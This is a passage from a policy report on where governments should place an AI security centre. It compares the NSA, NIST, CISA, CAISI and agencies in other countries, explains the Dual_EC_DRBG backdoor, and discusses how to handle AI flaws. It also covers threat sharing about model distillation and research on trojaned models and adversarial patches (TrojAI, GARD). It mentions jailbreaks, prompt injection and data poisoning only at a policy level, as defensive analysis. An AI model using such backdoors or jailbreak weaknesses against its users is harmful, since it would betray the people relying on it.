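Some people welcomed the merger, since computers and communications increasingly used the same technology. Others strongly disliked NSA's move beyond defence and intelligence, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987 to limit it. The President signed it on 8 January 1988, according to the Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which the act created. The act made the Bureau of Standards responsible for standards and guidelines to protect sensitive unclassified information in federal computers, while NSA kept responsibility for classified information. In July 1990 a new presidential directive brought executive policy into line with the act and removed all references to the private sector. At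 about the same time, NSA folded the centre's research and evaluations into the rest of the agency.

The act moved the responsibility to the bureau, soon renamed NIST, without moving the experts. NIST did not get several budget increases that the administration had requested. In 1989 it agreed to draw on NSA's expertise "to the greatest extent possible" when writing telecommunications security standards for sensitive unclassified data, and it gave up the right to develop competing product ratings. The National Research Council doubted that NIST could do the job on these terms.

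The Council instead proposed a separate institute, a private non-profit foundation chartered by Congress, with salaries outside government pay scales and a board drawn from government, manufacturers and users. Company subscriptions would pay for research, and manufacturers would pay for evaluations of their own products, so the foundation could add staff as demand rose. The Council estimated a budget of $15 million to $20 million. It also considered government-funded laboratories run by contractors such as MITRE, but these also develop systems for the government, so manufacturers might see them as competitors and withhold information.

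The plan's reliance on fees is a bigger weakness for AI than it was in 1991. Only a few companies make frontier models, so a foundation funded by their fees would depend heavily on the firms it tested. A state-funded body such as Britain's AI Security Institute avoids that dependence, but it still sees secret intelligence only when the agencies choose to share it.

### Britain, Germany and France

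Britain kept cyber defence and intelligence together. The National Cyber Security Centre began work in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. It combined GCHQ's information-security arm with the national computer emergency team and other units, so that companies and public bodies could get advice and help from one place. Ministers wanted it to draw on GCHQ's intelligence and skills. They also gave it a public name and offices in London, away from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham.

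Germany separated its information security office from its foreign intelligence service, the BND. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) opened on 1 January 1991 under an act of December 1990. It grew out of a BND cipher office. Shortly before the separation, the government had added computer security to that office's work and renamed it the ZSI, which then produced West Germany's counterpart to the Orange Book, the US criteria for evaluating computer security. The BSI came under the interior ministry and could advise companies and the public openly, which is awkward for a branch of a secret service. But the same ministry oversaw the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, which can also use unpatched flaws. The separation therefore reduced the conflict of interest without removing it, and critics have continued to ask for a more independent BSI.

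France created its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, by a decree of 7 July 2009, after a 2008 defence white paper called for a stronger response to computer attacks. ANSSI answers to the prime minister through the general secretariat for defence and national security, which gives it authority across government without making it part of a spy agency or of a ministry that runs the police. Other services collect foreign intelligence.

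Britain, Germany and France also differ in budgets, powers and the attacks they face, so their results do not show which arrangement protects a country best. The British case suggests that companies will work with a defensive body inside a signals agency if it has its own public identity. Germany and France have built respected technical agencies that are not part of a signals agency, but these agencies have to get intelligence from other organisations.

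### An agency that exploits flaws

The main objection to a signals-intelligence agency is that it collects intelligence partly by breaking into computers, so every flaw a developer fixes is one its operators can no longer use. This can distort a defensive centre's decisions even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose its researchers find a way to make a widely used model reveal private data, and a foreign ministry runs the same model. Officials who want to keep the flaw can name the target and describe the intelligence they expect, while the people a fix would protect are mostly strangers who do not know they are at risk. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often such decisions favour intelligence collection. The problem is especially serious with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a hostile army and an American hospital may be running identical copies.

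The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for producing the random numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. NSA supplied it, and NIST published it in 2006 as one of four recommended methods. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step, the generator holds a secret number s, outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, and uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

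If somebody chose the points so that P = dQ, and kept the number d, then sP = d(sQ). That person can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, and multiply the resulting point by d. This gives the next secret number, and with it everything the generator will produce afterwards. Anyone without d would have to calculate it from P and Q, which is not feasible.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In September 2013 the New York Times, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that NSA had deliberately put a weakness into the standard. NIST advised against using the method that month and later withdrew it. Nobody outside NSA has proved that the agency holds d, so the case rests on the leaked documents and the lack of a convincing public account of how NSA chose the points.

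Other parties can also exploit a hidden weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used the same generator. Independent researchers showed that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, which could let whoever chose the new value decrypt customers' traffic.

Dual_EC_DRBG is also evidence that choosing a civilian host does not by itself solve the problem, because NIST issued the standard. Outside experts who reviewed the case for NIST in 2014 recommended that it hire more cryptographers of its own and rely less on NSA. Congress had made NIST responsible for such standards in 1987 without giving it enough staff to question what NSA supplied.

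### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to use a flaw or report it. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the vendor and the public submits it to a board drawn from the intelligence agencies, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments. The members weigh the flaw's intelligence value against the harm if somebody else finds it. If they choose disclosure, the government tells the vendor. Otherwise agencies can go on using the flaw, and the board reconsiders it later. NSA provides the secretariat. The current policy dates from 15 November 2017 and exempts some flaws, such as those covered by an agreement with a foreign partner that restricts disclosure.

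The NSA claimed in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure does not measure how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them, or how dangerous the other 9 percent were. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for years, for example, and warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, the tool appeared online in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt hospitals across Britain.

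Some AI flaws fit this process well. A vendor can fix a bug in the software that runs a model, or a poisoned file in a public collection of models once someone identifies it. But a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is often one of thousands that exploit the same weakness. Developers may block that prompt without fixing the weakness, and the same trick may work on several companies' models. It is also unclear whether such a weakness counts as unknown when researchers have published the general method but not the particular prompt. The 2017 policy excludes some misuse of a product's ordinary features, and an agency could argue that this exclusion covers prompt injection.

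Section 6 of the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Warner, addresses this uncertainty. Its definition of an AI security vulnerability adds model theft and attacks on a model's safety or access controls to the list in Warner's 2024 bill. The agencies in the process would have 90 days to evaluate whether the process can handle such flaws and report to eight congressional committees. They would also have to consider whether vendors would receive too many notifications. If they found the process inadequate and thought the public interest justified reviewing AI flaws, they would have 30 more days to set up an adequate one.

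The section would also require the Director of National Intelligence to report on ordinary software flaws that AI systems discover. The report would cover how many there are, how they affect the equities process, and whether faster discovery by outsiders changes the case for disclosure. The last question may be the most important in the section, because keeping a flaw secret is worthwhile only while others fail to find it, and AI tools probably shorten that period.

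Section 6 leaves decisions about disclosing flaws to agencies that may want to use them. Those agencies would judge whether their own process was adequate, and the section would not require them to disclose any flaw or publish their report. A stronger version would make disclosure the default for AI flaws and require the government to publish yearly totals of the flaws it disclosed and those it kept secret.

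### Does offensive knowledge improve defence?

Supporters of the NSA model reply that people who break into systems know best how to protect them. NSA's record offers good evidence for this. In the 1970s, while the Bureau of Standards was developing the public Data Encryption Standard, NSA helped IBM strengthen it against a form of attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. In January 2020 the agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and publicly took credit for finding it.

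But the encryption standard also supports the objection. NSA's declassified history of the period records that the agency, whose experts had closed one weakness in the standard, also pressed for a shorter key, asking for 48 bits and settling for 56. A shorter key makes it easier to try every possibility, which suited an agency with some of the world's largest computers.

The reply therefore makes a strong case for giving defenders access to people with offensive experience, but a weaker one for putting the two groups under the same director. A civilian centre could borrow such people for a year or two, as long as its own staff knew enough to question their advice. In December 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended moving NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department. NSA instead merged its defensive and intelligence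 directorates in 2016, then created a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019.

An existing centre would lose time and staff if it moved. A legislature could reasonably leave threat sharing at NSA and place the work that depends most on outside trust, such as a test-bed, with NIST or a separate institute. If it wants everything at NSA, it can at least decide who handles the conflict. GCHQ published its equities process in 2018, under which the head of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs the oversight committee. This keeps the decision inside an intelligence agency but gives the defensive side a senior voice.

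The centre also needs a separate rule for flaws it finds in models lent by companies and for flaws reported by outside researchers. The centre should report these to the developer within a fixed number of days, and NSA's operators should not be able to use them in the meantime. Without that guarantee in law, a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against lending a model.

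## Dividing the work with cyber, standards and testing bodies

Wherever a government puts its AI security centre, other agencies will already have the legal powers, contacts or equipment for parts of the job. In the United States the NSA centre shares the field with CISA, NIST, CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories. Their formal positions in November 2026 were as follows:

| Body | Legal basis | Main audience | Powers |
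|---|---|---|---|
| NSA centre | Section 6504 (2024) and section 6601 (2025) | National security systems and defence contractors | Advises; NSA's director sets binding rules for national security systems |
| CISA | Act of 2018 | Civilian agencies and critical infrastructure | Binding directives to civilian agencies; advice to everyone else |
| NIST | Its own statute and federal information-security law | Civilian agencies and industry | Writes standards that can bind civilian agencies but are voluntary for companies |
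| CAISI | Direction from the Commerce Secretary; no statute of its own | AI developers and federal agencies | Tests models by agreement |
| Energy Department laboratories | Atomic energy and Energy Department statutes | The nuclear weapons programme, scientists and other agencies | Research and testing; no authority over AI developers |

None of these bodies can order a developer to fix a model it sells to private customers. They depend on persuasion, so it matters a lot whether companies know which one to call.

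### The NSA centre and CISA

Congress has assigned the NSA centre one specific product, the section 6601 guidance on theft and sabotage. That guidance must also identify weak points in the AI supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). NSA's director largely decides what else the centre does.

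The centre's place inside NSA may soon change. RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China* (2026) relays another outlet's report, based on current and former officials, that the director plans five new organisations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. They are due to be fully working by mid-January 2027. The centre could plausibly go to either the AI or the cybersecurity organisation. In the AI organisation, it might sit alongside staff whose main job is to expand NSA's own use of AI, and it could lose touch with the people who deal with intrusions at defence contractors.

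CISA has a much wider audience. Congress created it in 2018 to protect federal civilian networks and help the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, banks and hospitals. In January 2025 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which plans defences with companies, published a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents. CISA then lost about a third of its staff during 2025, and in July 2026 it still had only an acting director. The losses affect the NSA centre too, because if NSA learns of an attack on the AI systems that hospitals use, it needs CISA to reach the hospitals.

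CISA has also had to rebuild its formal links with industry. Homeland Security closed the main partnership council for critical infrastructure in March 2025. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the replacement, four types of council in which infrastructure owners exchange information and advise the department. The councils' authority lasts two years unless the Homeland Security secretary extends it.

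### NIST and CAISI

NIST writes the standards and reference works that the other agencies use, including the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues. It also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. In August 2026, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI (NIST, 2026). This gives NIST two separate ways to work on AI security for infrastructure operators, whom CISA also serves.

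CAISI is the part of NIST that tests AI models. The Commerce Secretary has made it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI and for joint research on it. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its other work in 2026 included an initiative on standards for AI agents and a project with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating systems without exposing confidential data (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

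CAISI has had a bad year as an institution. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has since doubled as acting director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told AP that its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

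Critics quoted by AP fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The second view is hard to reconcile with the ban on publication, though the White House may give more weight to findings it receives privately. The practical difficulty for the NSA centre is that its civilian partner has no permanent head to make agreements with and publishes no results that NSA's guidance could cite.

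CAISI is also short of money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year, but he told a hearing in July that it would probably need closer to $100 million. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it needed more, because testing specialists can easily earn more in industry.

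An earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), shows how limited a statutory CAISI might be. The centre could not compel a company to share data or enforce anything new, and no agency could use information that companies gave the centre to regulate them. The centre would have to coordinate with the secretaries of defence, energy and homeland security, but the relevant section does not mention NSA or its AI centre. The arrangement would end after six years.

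### The Energy Department's laboratories and the Pentagon

The Energy Department's laboratories have very large computers and staff cleared to work on nuclear weapons, both of which the smaller bodies lack. They can therefore judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a bomb, which few people at CAISI or in industry are able or legally allowed to do. In 2025 the department's nuclear security agency worked with Anthropic on a filter that distinguishes dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has had its own AI security research centre since 2023.

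These strengths have led some members of Congress to consider moving CAISI to the Energy Department, according to Transformer. They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote business, which may conflict with finding fault with American products. A move would bring CAISI closer to computers and classified work, but the Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, so it would have the same conflict to some degree. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of taking CAISI out of NIST and either placing it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there.

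According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to have a security policy for all its AI systems, a team to assess AI models across the department, and a task force on AI sandboxes (isolated environments for experiments). All three overlap with the work of an NSA centre that promotes secure adoption in military systems. The simplest division would have the Pentagon's team decide which models the armed forces may buy, while the NSA centre tells it how attackers are likely to target those models.

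### Which joint bodies still operate

The oldest joint body in the field is the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, set up in November 2024. The founding members included the Defense Department with NSA, Homeland Security with CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. They were to pool expertise on whether models could help with, for example, cyberattacks and nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

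The TRAINS taskforce survived the change of administration. In a May 2026 announcement, CAISI described a group of experts from different agencies who regularly gave feedback on its evaluations. That announcement is the latest public evidence of the taskforce, and it came before Fall's resignation. TRAINS probably still exists, but it has no statute, budget line or published reports, so an outsider would not notice if it stopped meeting.

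The administration created several more joint bodies in the second half of 2026. On 14 July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said that AI now finds flaws on an unprecedented scale. The clearinghouse is meant to keep companies from duplicating work on the same flaws. Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it. NSA was among the agencies the president had told to set it up, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

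Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, while the NSA centre works on attacks against AI systems. Their work overlaps when the software is part of an AI system, for example when a model finds a flaw in the program that a data centre uses to run other models.

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that the force has 120 days to make recommendations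 on subjects including how AI companies report breaches. Its recommendations could change the reporting channels described below before Congress finishes legislating on them.

Two other groups deal with the government's own systems. According to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*, the council of federal information security chiefs started a working group on AI security governance, which its acting head described on 14 October. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security systems called for re-establishing the Committee on National Security Systems, through which agencies agree security policy for those systems. The NSA centre would benefit from joining both, because a civilian agency and a military command may well buy the same model.

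### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain also separates cyber defence from model testing, but links the two more closely. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre responds to cyber attacks, while the AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, studies frontier models. Neither regulates AI companies, and the institute has no statute of its own.

AP calculates that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, counting only CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Transformer also counts half of a two-year loan of $10 million from a government technology fund, and says that the institute has almost six times as much as CAISI. By either estimate, the British institute has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. It also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

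The British institute seems to get more from its position too. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for recent models listed several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by CAISI. This is only indirect evidence, since CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not mention. Staff also move between the institute and the rest of government. The institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director. An official who has worked in both knows whom to contact when a model test reveals a possible intelligence matter.

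Canada divides the work similarly but has much less money for testing. Its Centre for Cyber Security is part of the signals-intelligence agency, while the Canadian AI Safety Institute is in the industry ministry and funds research through other bodies. The institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore keeps both functions outside its intelligence services. Its Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, and its AI safety institute is based at Nanyang Technological University.

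Neither country is a good model for sharing threat information with frontier developers, because most of those developers are American. They are better models for a government that mainly buys AI from abroad. Such a government needs a cyber agency that can advise buyers and a small research group that can understand other countries' test results. It may not need a separate AI security centre.

### Section 701 of the Senate's bill

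The American bodies overlap most in threat sharing. Section 701 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, would give the NSA centre a threat-sharing pilot programme. NSA's director would have to start the three-year pilot within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If that happened in late December 2026, the pilot would have to begin by late June 2027 and could run until mid-2030.

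The pilot would test whether the NSA can safely give companies intelligence about foreign actors who exploit American AI systems to spy, steal intellectual property or do other harm. The bill's relevant threats include break-ins, sabotage, tampering with training data and software, and techniques that extract a model's abilities to build a foreign copy. They also include hostile states' use of American models for propaganda, hacking, weapons design or surveillance, so the pilot would cover misuse as well as counter-AI.

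A participant must develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure they depend on, and must provide these services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. Both cloud companies and model developers can qualify. But a start-up that sells only to hospitals would be ineligible, even if foreign spies were copying its model. A developer could also lose its place by losing its defence contracts. This is a realistic risk, since RedState mentions a Pentagon ban on Anthropic that NSA reportedly got around to use one of the company's models.

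The definition also has a drafting problem, because it requires a participant to be a "United States citizen", a term that fits an individual better than a company. The drafters presumably meant American companies, which the usual legal term, "United States person", would have covered.

NSA's director would set the other entry requirements. They could include good security, an agreement on handling secrets, and either staff with security clearances or a willingness to get more people cleared. The director could not select companies in a way that gave some a commercial advantage, or exclude a company for its political views. These rules conflict to some extent, because a large contractor already has cleared staff and secure rooms, while a small developer may wait many months for its first clearance and hear about threats later than its competitors.

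Companies could receive intelligence individually, in groups, or through another mechanism that NSA runs. The centre would have to write procedures for making secret reports usable. One common method is the tear line, which separates secret details above it from a summary that less trusted readers may see. For example, the writer might describe an intercepted conversation between two engineers at a foreign laboratory above the line, and write below it only that the laboratory is buying accounts through a particular reseller. A developer can act on the summary without learning how NSA got the information.

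The pilot's usefulness would depend heavily on what analysts put below the line. A statement that foreign actors are interested in American models would be safe to release but useless, since every developer already knows that. Developers need names, payment details, network addresses or query patterns, but these are also the details most likely to reveal a source.

The bill would let companies use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity against American AI systems. Without the director's permission, they could share it only with intelligence agencies and other companies eligible for the pilot, whether or not those companies had joined. CISA and CAISI are not intelligence agencies, so a company that learned about an attack from NSA could not tell either of them without that permission, even if CAISI were testing the company's next model.

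Information that companies give the government would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, so a journalist or competitor could not get it with a records request. The company would also keep its trade-secret protection. Without these guarantees, few developers would describe how somebody had copied their model. But the public would learn little about how common such attacks are. The section's only required report would go to the intelligence committees near the end of the pilot. It would have to be unclassified, but NSA would not have to publish it.

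Section 701 also prohibits the sharing mechanism from setting standards, requirements or best practices for AI. The centre could use the pilot to warn developers that a foreign group was opening accounts with stolen student identities, but not to tell them how to verify their customers. The restriction leaves standards to NIST and may reassure companies that a voluntary exchange will not turn into regulation, but it is awkward for a centre that has a separate duty to write security guidance. The sensible approach would be to turn lessons from the pilot into general guidance later, without identifying the companies or sources involved.

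### Warner's version and the civilian channels

Section 7 of Senator Warner's 2026 bill contains a similar pilot, with much of the same wording. This pilot would be open to companies that serve any federal agency, and NSA would have to consult CISA when setting it up. A separate process, led by CISA with NSA and NIST, would produce best practices on supply-chain risks. This looks better than section 701, which keeps standards work out of its pilot without assigning it to anyone.

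The bill would also protect companies from lawsuits for sharing information with the government or with each other under the section. Section 701 has no such protection, and a developer that handed over customers' queries might reasonably worry about being sued. But Warner's pilot is narrower, covering only the supply chains of AI models that the federal government buys, and it restricts companies more tightly. They could not pass intelligence to anybody without authorisation, and the bill makes no exception for other eligible companies.

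Several civilian channels exist or have been proposed alongside the two pilots:

| Channel | Status in November 2026 | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | Proposed in the AI Action Plan of July 2025; a private body uses the same name | Critical infrastructure companies | Threats to AI security |
| Sharing under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Existing, with an unstable legal basis | Any company | Signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them |
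| CISA's vulnerability disclosure programme and Gold Eagle | Operating | Software makers, AI developers and infrastructure companies | Flaws in software |
| Incident database at NIST | Proposed in Warner's bill | Companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups | Security and safety incidents |

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is an association in which companies from one industry warn each other about attacks. Banks and electricity companies have had them for decades. The AI Action Plan, the White House's 2025 programme for AI policy, called for one on AI, led by Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. In October 2025 a body called AI-ISAC opened at an industry association in Florida, according to its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).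 It is not the government's centre, but two former Homeland Security officials spoke at its launch, and a company looking for the official centre could easily join this one by mistake.

The 2015 act gives companies legal protection, including from some lawsuits and antitrust claims, when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. The antitrust protection matters for AI developers because they compete with each other. The Congressional Research Service reported in April 2026 that the act had expired on 30 January. It appears to have been in force again by November, but a company's lawyers would have to check before relying on it.

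Gold Eagle passes on reports of flaws through the platform that CISA already used for its vulnerability disclosure programme, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Researchers and software makers use the platform to agree on a fix before a flaw becomes public. Reusing it was sensible because software makers did not have to learn a new system and CISA could remove duplicate reports in one place.

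### Following one report through the channels

Suppose an American developer notices that the users of 3,000 accounts are asking its model carefully varied questions about mathematics and programming, day and night, and saving the full reasoning. They use false names but pay their bills. The developer suspects that a foreign laboratory is distilling the model. No one has broken into its systems, and it may have only part of the evidence, because the same laboratory could be doing this to other companies.

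Through the section 701 pilot, the developer could give NSA the payment details, network addresses and a sample of the queries. Analysts would compare these with foreign intelligence and might identify the laboratory. The centre could then write a tear line for the other participants, who would search their records for the same reseller. This is probably the best route, since only an intelligence agency is likely to know who is behind the accounts. But developers without defence contracts would receive no warning, and the laboratory could move on to them.

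Warner's pilot would reach more companies, but it would cover the case only if the federal government had bought the model. The foreign attackers his bill refers to are hostile states and entities that such a state controls or directs, so a private Chinese company that copied a model for its own profit might fall outside it. Section 701 uses much the same terms without defining them, so NSA's lawyers would have to decide who counts.

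If the developer sent the report to an AI-ISAC, it could reach hundreds of banks, hospitals and power companies, but hardly any of them could act on it, because they use models and do not sell access to them. The few members that needed the warning would be other developers, several of which already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. An AI-ISAC would be much more useful for reporting an attack on buyers, such as a poisoned software package that many infrastructure companies had installed.

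CISA would have trouble classifying the report. Its disclosure programme handles fixable flaws, and here the model answered paying customers as intended. Under the 2015 act, using false identities to get past account checks could count as defeating a security control, but ordinary-looking queries might not qualify. An analyst could reasonably close the case as a breach of the company's terms of service. If CISA accepted the report, it could share it with other departments, including Defense, under the act's procedures. NSA might then receive the report a second time and mistake it for independent confirmation.

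CAISI has no formal channel for such reports, but it may well be the office that the developer knows best. It also evaluates foreign models, so it could compare the suspected copy's answers and mistakes with the original's to help show whether the distillation had worked. NSA would want that result, and CAISI would want to know which laboratory NSA suspected so that it could test the right model. Neither pilot requires the two to exchange this information. They could discuss it in the TRAINS taskforce if the right people attended and had the necessary clearances.

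NSA might end up knowing who the attacker was, CAISI how good the copy was, and CISA which American servers the accounts had used, while the developer knew none of this. The three agencies could also count the case as three attacks in their statistics. Section 4 of Warner's bill addresses double counting in NIST's proposed database by requiring a single identifier for all reports of one incident. Congress could apply the same rule to every reporting channel. It could also require the agency that first receives a report to forward it within a fixed time, perhaps two working days, and tell the company who is handling it.

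Section 703 of S. 4615 would add another register by requiring the intelligence community to track compromises of its own AI systems, but it would not require the same categories or identifiers that NIST uses. Some of these incidents would have to stay secret, but a shared format would still let NSA's staff see that an attack on an agency matched one on a company.

### One lead agency or several

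The simplest argument for a single lead agency is that a company under attack would have one number to call and would not have to explain the same incident to four agencies while it was still going on. Congress would also know which agency to hold responsible when a warning failed to arrive. Fewer specialists would be needed, which matters because CAISI cannot match industry salaries and CISA has lost so many staff.

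But naming a lead does not give it authority. CAISI has been industry's designated contact since 2025. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before that model went offline. Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which cabinet members and White House staff fought over among themselves. Officials could ignore CAISI because no law required them to consult it.

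Several agencies can also do things that a single agency cannot. An academic who would never send a finding to NSA may send it to NIST, and NSA may get briefings from intelligence agencies that would never brief a standards body. Duplication has some value because if NSA's reorganisation goes badly or the White House stops CAISI from publishing, the remaining agencies can continue part of the work. Independent testers can also check each other, as CAISI and the British institute can under their agreement to share research and testing.

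It would probably be better to give each function one lead agency and companies one point of contact. NSA would lead on identifying foreign attackers, CISA on warning infrastructure operators, CAISI on measuring what models can do, and the rest of NIST on standards. CISA is the natural point of contact because it already receives reports from every industry, but only if Congress funds enough staff to sort them. A company with classified information could still go directly to NSA, which would then have to tell CISA whatever it safely could.

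A failing division of labour is fairly easy to recognise. Companies complain that two agencies have asked for the same data, or stop reporting because they never hear back. Agencies issue conflicting advice within weeks of each other. Staff at one agency learn from the newspapers about an attack that another has known about for a month.

### Agreements, joint work and borrowed staff

Agencies can coordinate their work through a written agreement, usually called a memorandum of understanding. CAISI signed one in March 2026 with the General Services Administration, which runs a shared platform where federal agencies try out AI tools. In principle, the agreement works because each side has something the other lacks. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), CAISI supplies methods for measuring performance and security, along with guidelines for assessing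 tools before agencies deploy them, and the General Services Administration has the platform and the users.

An agreement between the NSA centre and CAISI should say which kinds of report each must forward and how quickly, who may see companies' data, and which official decides when the two disagree. It should also give CAISI a way to warn a developer about a danger that NSA wants to keep secret. Such agreements are not enforceable in practice, and a new director can let one lapse. Congress could make them last longer by requiring both agencies to sign one and send it to the relevant committees. The Senate's 2024 drafts would at least have required the NSA centre to coordinate with NIST, and Congress could restore that duty with very little effort.

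Agencies can also publish advice under a joint name, which forces them to resolve their differences before readers see the text. Joint boards can make them do the same before a decision. Warner's bill would create one at NIST to work out which AI capabilities pose a serious risk. NIST, the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, CISA and NSA would all choose members, and outside experts would join them. Such a board has more legal weight than TRAINS, but it must arrange bylaws, votes and clearances, so it is better suited to questions that can wait than to an attack in progress.

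For urgent cases, the most useful tool is probably the detail, in which one agency lends an employee to another for a year or two. An NSA analyst working at CAISI could see at once that a strange test result matched something in secret reporting, and would know whom to ask for permission to say so. A CAISI researcher at NSA could tell analysts which reports of a stolen model were technically plausible. Britain's institute has benefited from such contacts. But the host must limit what information borrowed staff can take back to their own agency. Developers lend CAISI models with some safeguards removed, and they might stop if they thought an NSA employee was looking for weaknesses for the agency's hackers.

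## Setting up a counter-AI research programme

Section 6504 does not list research among the NSA centre's functions, so the director would have to start a programme under the open-ended clause or rely on work that other agencies pay for. DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, and IARPA, its counterpart for the American intelligence agencies, have already run such programmes. Britain has funded a laboratory for the subject, and its AI Security Institute has run a large experiment with a company.

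### Choosing the questions

Public money does the most good when it funds research on attacks that would hurt the state but that companies have little reason to study. A firm that sells chatbots will test them against jailbreaks, because its users try new ones every day, but it has much less reason to find out whether a painted pattern can hide a truck from a military drone.

Companies may also study a weakness and not publish the results. Training dozens of models only to damage them produces nothing to sell, and publishing the results may worry customers. But some companies publish such work, so a centre should ask them what they are already doing before it pays for the same experiment.

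Classified knowledge helps with only some research questions. Intelligence officers may know which models a hostile army runs, or what an attacker has already tried against American models. They have no advantage in finding out how much poisoned text it takes to compromise a language model, and other scientists can check the answer only if the work is public. A centre could therefore publish its general research and classify only the parts that concern a particular target or source.

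It also helps to decide at the start who will use the results. IARPA did this for TrojAI, its programme on hidden triggers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that many organisations cannot see the training data of the models they acquire. IARPA therefore asked for tests that a buyer could run on a finished model. This choice meant that TrojAI did little work on finding poisoned data before training.

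### GARD and deceptive inputs

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on evasion attacks, in February 2019. According to DARPA (2019), defences at the time protected only against specific attacks that their designers had chosen in advance. The agency wanted defences that would work against whole classes of attack.

In its solicitation for *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA planned several awards in one technical area and a single award in the other. Intel led one of the teams, working with the Georgia Institute of Technology, under a four-year contract that Intel described only as "multimillion-dollar".

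The programme's most visible products are its public tools. Armory is a virtual test-bed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and run it again. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that started outside the programme and was developed further by GARD's researchers (DARPA, 2021). The tools also include a public set of images for testing defences against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a real scene (ExecutiveGov, 2021).

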